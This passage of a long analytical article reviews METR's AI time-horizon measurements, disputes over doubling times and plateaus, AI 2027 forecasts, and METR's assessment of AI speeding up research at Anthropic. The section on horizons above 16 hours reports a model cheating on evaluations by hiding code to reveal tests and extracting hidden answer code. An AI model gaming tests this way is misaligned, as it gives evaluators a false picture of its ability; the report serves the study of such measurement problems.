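4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line.

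The curve in the third step is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This S-curve compares short and long tasks for a single model, so it has no bearing on whether progress over the years will level off. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, it gives these chances:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
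|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

The line in the fifth step is ln h = a + b·d, where d is the release date in years. The doubling time is ln 2 / b, so a slope of 1.19 means horizons double every 0.58 years, or seven months.

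The horizon measures how long tasks take a human expert, though people often mistake it for the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than the expert. A model also does not have a 50% chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The experts started each task without prior context, as a new employee or freelancer would. Somebody who already knew the code would often need less time.

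### A shrinking doubling time

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the trend in March 2025. Models almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on those that took more than about four hours. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

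METR predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings from one hour. At seven months each, those doublings take a little over four years.

In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its tasks, adding 73 and removing 15 for a total of 228. The number estimated to take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, about six and a half months, on both the old and new tasks, though METR had to reuse the old results for the oldest models. The estimates for recent years changed more. In November 2026 a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

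| Published | Tasks | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Original | Since 2023 | 165 days |
| January 2026 | Revised | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | Original | Since 2024 | 109 days |
| January 2026 | Revised | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Revised again, with much longer tasks | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

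Two things shorten the doubling time in this table. Horizons grew faster in later years, so a later starting date gives a steeper line. Costa's audit found that the revised tasks also make the line steeper. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214.

METR gives a 95% range of 107 to 161 days for its estimated doubling time of 131 days. The November estimate, about 110 days, is just inside that range, so the two estimates are compatible with a constant rate since 2023. Both are well below the original estimate of seven months.

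The faster growth may also be specific to the kind of work METR tests. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted these subjects, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

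Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. A forecaster who wanted the figure for the end of 2026, thirteen months later, only had to choose a doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 13 months | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.9 | 18 hours |
| 131 days | 3.0 | 41 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.6 | 61 hours |
| 89 days | 4.4 | 109 hours |

The starting point was also uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. With the 131-day doubling time, the two ends of that range lead to 23 and 99 hours. Over a period this short, uncertainty about the starting point matters about as much as uncertainty about the doubling time.

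Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, made her forecast on 14 January 2026. She noted that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours and raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) withdrew that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, by then at METR, no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though it might not be possible to measure.

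The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself. Its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which included the 6.4 hours that a seven-month doubling would have predicted for that date. But Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Outside METR's tests, AI agents had written a C compiler and converted a large computer game to run on a new system, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. That evidence justified raising the forecast, although it could not support a precise new one.

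Other forecasters expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, when the total training budget would begin to limit the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown, but the forecast period has another year left.

A year earlier, the same expansion had produced smaller gains than Ryan Greenblatt had thought possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had seen good arguments that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon almost two doublings short of eight hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without any very large jump.

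### The case for a plateau

Alexander's leading example of a premature plateau was a logistic fit published in February 2026, between Cotra's forecast and her retraction. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, fitted a single logistic curve to METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

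A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. A curve with its inflection point between those two values would level off between three and four hours.

The Wharton team then offered an explanation. They suggested that pretraining had driven progress until its cost became prohibitive, and that reasoning had taken over. Their second model multiplies the two:

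horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each depend on the release date, and the reasoning term is zero for a model that does not reason at length. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each term contributes. The team tried logistic curves, exponentials and flexible curves called splines for the two terms. With logistic curves, the base term's inflection point was in November 2024 and the reasoning term's would be in June 2026. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattened.

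The logistic version had a mean squared error of 204, against 512 for the splines and 2,875 for the exponentials. METR's line had an error of 340, and the single logistic curve had an error of 27. The team fitted the single curve to minimise this error, but METR did not choose its line that way. The team members acknowledge that the comparison with METR is unfair, that their combined models have more adjustable parameters, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

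They also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is a product of k logistic curves:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2. The product goes through three phases:

1. Before time 0, it grows in proportion to e^(kx).
2. Between the first and last inflection points, it is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
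3. After the last inflection point, at time kα, it stays between ¼ and 1.

When quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates add. Each technology contributes a growth rate of about 1 until its inflection point and then almost nothing. With four technologies, the total rate starts at 4 and falls to 3, 2, 1 and finally zero. The first slowdown lengthens the doubling time by only a third, which would be easy to miss in noisy data.

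The theorem makes the idea of stacked technologies precise, but it assumes a fixed number of technologies, each with a ceiling, so a plateau follows almost by definition. If researchers find another technology, the product gains another factor. The simplified version also implies that growth can only slow down, while METR's doubling time had become shorter. It leaves out the "1 +" in the fitted model's formula, which allows growth to speed up for a while as reasoning goes from a negligible contribution to the dominant one.

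### Hours and logarithms

METR's data looked exponential to METR and logistic to the Wharton team mainly because the two groups measured errors differently. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. The Wharton team fitted their single curve to the horizon itself. A curve that is 20% too low misses by one minute for a model with a five-minute horizon, and by about 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes. Because the fit squares the errors, the second miss counts about 1,200 times as much as the first.

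The models of 2019 to 2023 therefore have almost no effect on a fit to raw times, which follows the last few points. Those points happened to rise in a nearly straight line. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days after o3's release in April 2025, it would have reached 202 minutes by the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but METR measured 173. That 15% shortfall helped put the fitted inflection point in the past, though it could easily be noise, since METR's range for the model ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

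Fitting the logarithm of the times is a better way to find the trend than fitting the raw times, because METR's measurements are uncertain by a similar factor for every model rather than by the same number of minutes. For both GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the range runs from roughly half the central estimate to roughly twice it.

That does not make the logarithm of a horizon a true scale of ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. Going from one hour to two may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from eight to sixteen. The straight line on METR's graph is evidence that horizons grow exponentially, but no choice of axis can establish that AI ability does too.

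Later models soon passed the single curve's ceiling. METR published an estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, too late for the paper's data. The range for that estimate extended below two hours, but the whole range for Opus 4.6 was above the ceiling. The combined model allowed more growth, but Opus 4.6's estimate was already 12 hours in February. Doubling every seven months from Opus 4.5's estimate would have given a shorter time than that even by late June. METR's November estimate does not show the flattening that was due in July either.

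The Wharton team wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible, so it would be unfair to count their curve as a failed prediction. They were right that METR's forecast assumes new breakthroughs will keep arriving when old methods run out. But METR's data did not show that growth was already slowing. METR rejects logistic fits because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

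### Horizons above 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and a few more or fewer successes can change the estimate a lot.

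The top of the range for Opus 4.6 was already more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equivalent to 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The lengths of the long tasks were also less certain, because in the January revision METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

Cheating also makes the measured horizon uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

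METR could count cheating as failure because the model did not do the task. But a model that found a forbidden shortcut may also have been able to do the task without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability.

Very long tasks pose a deeper problem, according to Cotra, because few projects lasting months are as hard to divide as the search for a bug that takes an hour to find. Several people cannot usefully share that search, since each step depends on what the last one revealed, but a team can split a month-long project into parts and work on them at the same time. METR tries to exclude work that splits up easily, and would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

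If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage much bigger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Its horizon, measured in the time one person would need, could then rise suddenly. Cotra doubts that this approach would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues proposed instead measuring the time a large team would need. That would make the scale more meaningful for long projects, but researchers would have to refit the trend, and timing whole teams would cost even more than timing individuals.

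### Tasks that need judgment

The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. Open-ended tasks matter because most work has no automatic test of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

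These tasks bear directly on whether AI can do research by itself, which involves choosing questions as well as writing code. Reinforcement learning works best where software can reward a correct answer immediately. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction is any good, so the method has much less feedback to learn from.

Models seem to be improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Five tasks are a much smaller basis for a trend than the 228 behind the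 January estimates.

Earlier METR studies had found a similar weakness in software. Models did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when it was graded by automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be too badly documented or organised for a colleague to use.

Epoch AI found the same kind of gap when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard it expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

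### Robust growth rates and uncertain levels

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed METR's public data and found that doubling times were robust to the choice of estimation method, but the horizons themselves were not. The mathematics of the fit helps explain this. If METR's experts took three times as long on every task as an experienced insider would, every horizon would be three times too long. Correcting the error would lower the whole line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same.

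An error that affects only long tasks changes the growth rate, but not by much. On the revised tasks, horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. If the estimated times for the longest tasks were so inflated that Opus 4.5's true horizon was only half as long, there would have been 5.5 doublings, or one every 179 days. The growth rate would then be lower by less than a fifth.

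So METR's data are better evidence of how fast models are improving on its tasks than of how much work they can take over today. The trend's robustness to reanalysis of the same tasks also doesn't show whether horizons grow at the same pace in other kinds of work. METR did find exponential growth in several other fields, though the lengths of the horizons differed greatly between them, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

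### Horizons inside the companies

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on how well its models do tasks set by its staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. The models did worse on the staff's tasks than on those in METR's original set, which are easier to check. Google had published similar figures with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

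Three days later, the technology writer Ramez Naam used both companies' data to criticize forecasts built on METR's graph. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the same models, he estimated that the horizon on METR's scale was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in AI 2027, a scenario that assumed the trend would speed up, were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

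Naam also estimated that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The earlier ratios of 33 and 41 are a fairer measure of the gap between benchmarks and real work, because the larger ones compare the companies' figures with the leading model at the time.

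Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to be able to score them, which fits the results on judgment. But he estimated his METR time horizons from ECI scores rather than measuring them directly, and some of the estimates extend the relationship between the two beyond the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably. He acknowledges the objection that the ECI may not be the ideal measure for this.

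A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic has published no comparable data and redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The third objection is that some of the tasks employees request may be impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other. METR removes faulty tasks when it finds them, but a company's records may include many impossible requests, and at 80% reliability even a modest share has a large effect. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If its success falls with length as in the earlier example, with a β of 0.86, this cuts its 80% horizon fivefold. If 19% are impossible, the cut is more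 than thirtyfold, enough to produce almost all of the gap that Naam found at OpenAI. At 20%, the model would have to complete all the remaining requests, and above 20% even a perfect model could not reach 80% overall.

This shows that an 80% horizon is a fragile way to compare a cleaned-up benchmark with everyday requests, but it does not show that impossible tasks caused the gap. A comparison at 50% would be much safer, because even if 19% of requests were impossible, the 50% horizon would fall by less than half.

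If the gap is real and constant, the forecast gains should still arrive, but later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would take about 18 months to do in office work what they now do on the benchmark. At one doubling every seven months, they would take almost three years.

Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. A constant share of impossible tasks cannot explain that, because it would lower every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. But employees might have handed over harder work as the models improved, much as Waymo's cars recorded more disengagements per mile when they moved to more difficult driving. Four months is also barely longer than one doubling at METR's latest rate,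 so a single weak release or a change in what staff asked for could explain the difference. If the slower growth continues through 2027, it will be much harder to dismiss, and the 18-month delay will prove too short.

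## Forecasts that AI progress will speed itself up

Forecasters who extend METR's trend line assume that time horizons will keep doubling at a steady pace. Others expect the doubling to speed up, because AI models increasingly do the research that produces better AI models.

Suppose a time horizon takes four and a half months to double. If the doubling time stays the same, ten doublings take 45 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 29 months, twenty take 40, and the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. A forecast of accelerating growth needs evidence that the growth rate is rising and will keep rising, which means measuring the rate at several times.

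### The self-improvement loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three stages:

1. A more capable model does more research work, or better work.
2. The extra labour adds to the total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments.
3. The extra effort produces a more capable model, and the cycle repeats.

Two things can weaken the loop. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. They also need chips to test their ideas, and adding researchers does not increase the supply of chips.

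A small example shows how much these two limits matter. Suppose AI does all of a company's research, the number of chips is fixed, and the software takes 12 months to become twice as efficient. The same chips can then do twice as much research labour. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months.

If experiments need computing power, doubling the labour helps less. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which

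software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the labour alone then multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46. The next doubling takes 12 × 1.5 / 1.46 = 12.3 months, so progress slows slightly. The table shows how long the fifth doubling would take.

| Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Only labour matters | Labour and compute both matter |
|---|---|---|
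| 1.2 times | 1.6 months | 5.4 months |
| 1.5 times | 3.8 months | 13 months |
| 2.5 times | 29 months | 102 months |

Progress accelerates throughout the top row and slows throughout the bottom row. In the middle row, the outcome depends on whether experiments need more chips.

Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson's analysis, has argued that the research effort needed to improve AI software is probably growing more slowly than the software is improving. That would put the true multiple below 2, so progress would accelerate if it depended only on labour. Forethought names a fixed supply of computing power as one of two main obstacles to this acceleration.

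### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of such a loop, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes a fictional American company that automates its own research. In March 2027 the company develops a superhuman coder, which can do any programming task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated, with wide error margins, that superintelligence would follow about a year later even if training compute did not increase.

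The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for all this to happen, but their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 when the scenario appeared. Readers often mistake the scenario for a prediction that it would all happen in 2027.

The model behind the forecast gave a lot of weight to a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially. The blogger titotal objected that this curve had neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good fit to past data. With the model's median settings, the 80% time horizon would eventually rise from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Titotal asked what could make an AI system so much more reliable in that time, when computing power, data and staff would hardly change. The forecasting model already included AI's help with research separately, so using that help to justify the curve would count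 it twice.

Oddly, the date the curve predicts also depends little on how capable models are today, which METR had measured. In the 10% example, a horizon of one second would become infinite after 45 months, the same time as a horizon of 15 minutes.

One of the scenario's authors replied under titotal's critique that the curve didn't affect the result much, and that a faster exponential, together with an argument about AI helping with research, would have given similar dates and attracted less criticism. The author also defended the idea behind the curve by arguing that the skills needed for a very long task may differ little from those needed for one twice as long, so later doublings should be easier. That is plausible, and Cotra's point that long projects divide into shorter ones supports it, but it doesn't justify any particular rate at which doubling times shorten.

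Titotal also applied the model's formula for AI's effect on research speed to earlier years. The formula gave a speed-up factor of about 1.1 for 2025 but 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing research down by 40%. A commenter pointed out that researchers would have worked without a tool that slowed them down, so the true factor could never have been below 1. This answers the objection, but if the formula applies only from the time AI became useful, there were almost no past data to test it on.

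### Revisions in both directions

The AI 2027 team has since changed its forecasts several times. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of programming three to five years later than the team's old model did, largely because the team now expected AI to help less with research before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to 75%, but the research speed-up was much further behind the scenario.

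In April the forecast moved the other way, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo had concluded from new METR results that the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon such a system would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

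By August the group preferred a different measure, because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the method assumes that x − 1 grows exponentially, where x is how many times as fast programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months for x − 1, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. So x − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

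Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, programming speed-up and revenue all gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. The group changed its forecast again within three months.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The reason was an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026, with far better access to internal data than outsiders usually get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

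The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is not real.

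Unreleased internal models make it much harder to defend the view that AI progress made one jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read that way. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

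Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

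Published evidence therefore supports the figure of 1.9, while the figure of 80% is mostly METR's judgment. METR says the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations. Even the published evidence mainly concerns tasks with clear answers, on benchmarks that Anthropic's models have increasingly saturated.

### A superhuman researcher in 2027

Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, taking the extra 0.7 as roughly 80% of the extra 0.9. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

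Kokotajlo and his coauthors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

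When an outcome that a model gave a 4% chance occurs, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. If the true acceleration is 1.4, as in METR's calculation with all developers, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.4, then the speed-up due to AI is about 1.3. That would have been much less surprising, since it is at the top of the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

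Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several methods:

| What they extrapolate or assume | Superhuman AI researcher | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models' skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at the recent rate | July to September 2027 | Recent rate of AI progress |
| The speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff estimates |
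| AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 | Anthropic's figures on automation |
| Each extra ECI point keeps adding more to the research speed-up | July or December 2027 | ECI scores, with or without staff estimates |
| Automated research accelerates without extra compute (Davidson's simple model) | During 2027 | The assumption itself |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 | METR's estimates |

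These six forecasts are far from independent because they draw on a few kinds of data, mostly from one company and the past year or so. An error in the AECI scores would affect several of them. Anthropic's automation figures come from ratings by its own models. Davidson's model predicts rapid acceleration only if the loop is strong enough, which is the point in dispute. The method that relies entirely on staff estimates gives the latest date, even though staff may well exaggerate.

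The full model is also sensitive to small additions. Requiring it to match one more estimate of the recent past, that the speed-up due to AI was only 1.2 in May, led to a later date than February.

### How much faster researchers work

Cotra, by now at METR but not involved in the study, worked out what it implies for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped them up by far more than a factor of two:

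1. Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so software had to make up the whole difference. If each normally contributes half, software progress must triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.
2. Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If both are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen by a factor of about four to nine.
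3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more labour still, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff report about twelvefold.

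That agreement is weak support, because the staff gave their estimates by adding emoji to informal Slack polls, and people judge their own productivity badly. In a trial in early 2025, programmers who used AI took 19% longer to finish their tasks but believed it had made them faster. METR (2026), which ran the trial, thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more now, but calls its newer data very weak evidence of how much. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

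Counts of code don't rely on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this would make researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption is doubtful because AI can easily produce long-winded code.

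Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the large estimates are implausible. In Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers than losing its AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full speed-up must be larger, but it would have to be much larger to reach tenfold.

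### The case for a compute bottleneck

Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, because otherwise they would spend their extra time waiting for results.

Suppose software progress has become 2.5 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, labour must have risen 5.3-fold if research compute stayed on trend, but only threefold if compute was at twice its trend level. If labour and compute rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44% for AI labour, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

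The distinction matters for a forecast, even though one could credit AI with the whole effect because it would still be the reason for buying or reallocating the chips. A company can shift chips to research quickly, but once it has shifted most of what it can spare, research compute can grow only as fast as the company's total supply, so part of the acceleration would be a one-off.

Davidson's verdict on the three stages of the loop is mixed. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he had believed, because that labour seems to have grown very quickly for a given rise in capability. The link from research effort to better models also looks somewhat stronger, since some of the extra progress came from factors other than AI.

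But Davidson's view of the middle stage, in which computing power limits what the labour can do, has hardly changed. On 12 November, he first wrote that a twofold speed-up without a bottleneck "rules out" the strongest claims about compute. Six days later, he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme of them. A milder bottleneck would not affect today's pace but would stop the acceleration at several times that pace. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers could not discover them without larger training runs.

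METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, which is some evidence on the other side. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so outside readers can't tell how strong that evidence is.

Google DeepMind's recovery is also some evidence that AI speeding up its own development does not yet decide which company leads. According to Tadepalli, Google DeepMind's latest models have closed much of the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models, although its internal models had seemed weaker. If better internal models were now the main source of progress, OpenAI and Anthropic should have pulled away. They may still be ahead with models they have not released.

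Even a superhuman AI researcher would not show that AI can soon do all other work. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slow progress often expect AI to stall on other jobs, because data on those jobs are hard to collect. METR studied research at one AI company, so its findings have little bearing on whether AI will stall on other jobs.

### What a year of faster growth can show

A process that compounds has to keep getting faster, but for a year it can look almost the same as a single jump to a higher, steady pace. The table compares a steady pace of 1.9 times the old one with a pace that rises smoothly from 1.2 to 2.85 times the old one in the first year and then keeps rising at the same rate. Progress is measured in years of progress at the old pace.

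| Period | Steady | Compounding |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| April to October 2026 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| October 2026 to April 2027 | 0.95 | 1.78 |
| April to October 2027 | 0.95 | 2.75 |

Both cases give 1.9 years' worth of progress in the first year. In each half of that year they differ by only about 0.2, while METR's interval for the whole year runs from 1.5 to 2.8. In the second year, one case gives 1.9 and the other 4.5.

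Progress has also accelerated before without a feedback loop. The Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI could still do little research. METR's account of the past year is compatible with other factors having started the acceleration in late 2025 and AI having taken over later. In that case, AI may so far have sustained the faster pace without raising it further. The loop remains a good reason to expect more acceleration, but a year of scores is not enough to confirm that it has begun to compound.

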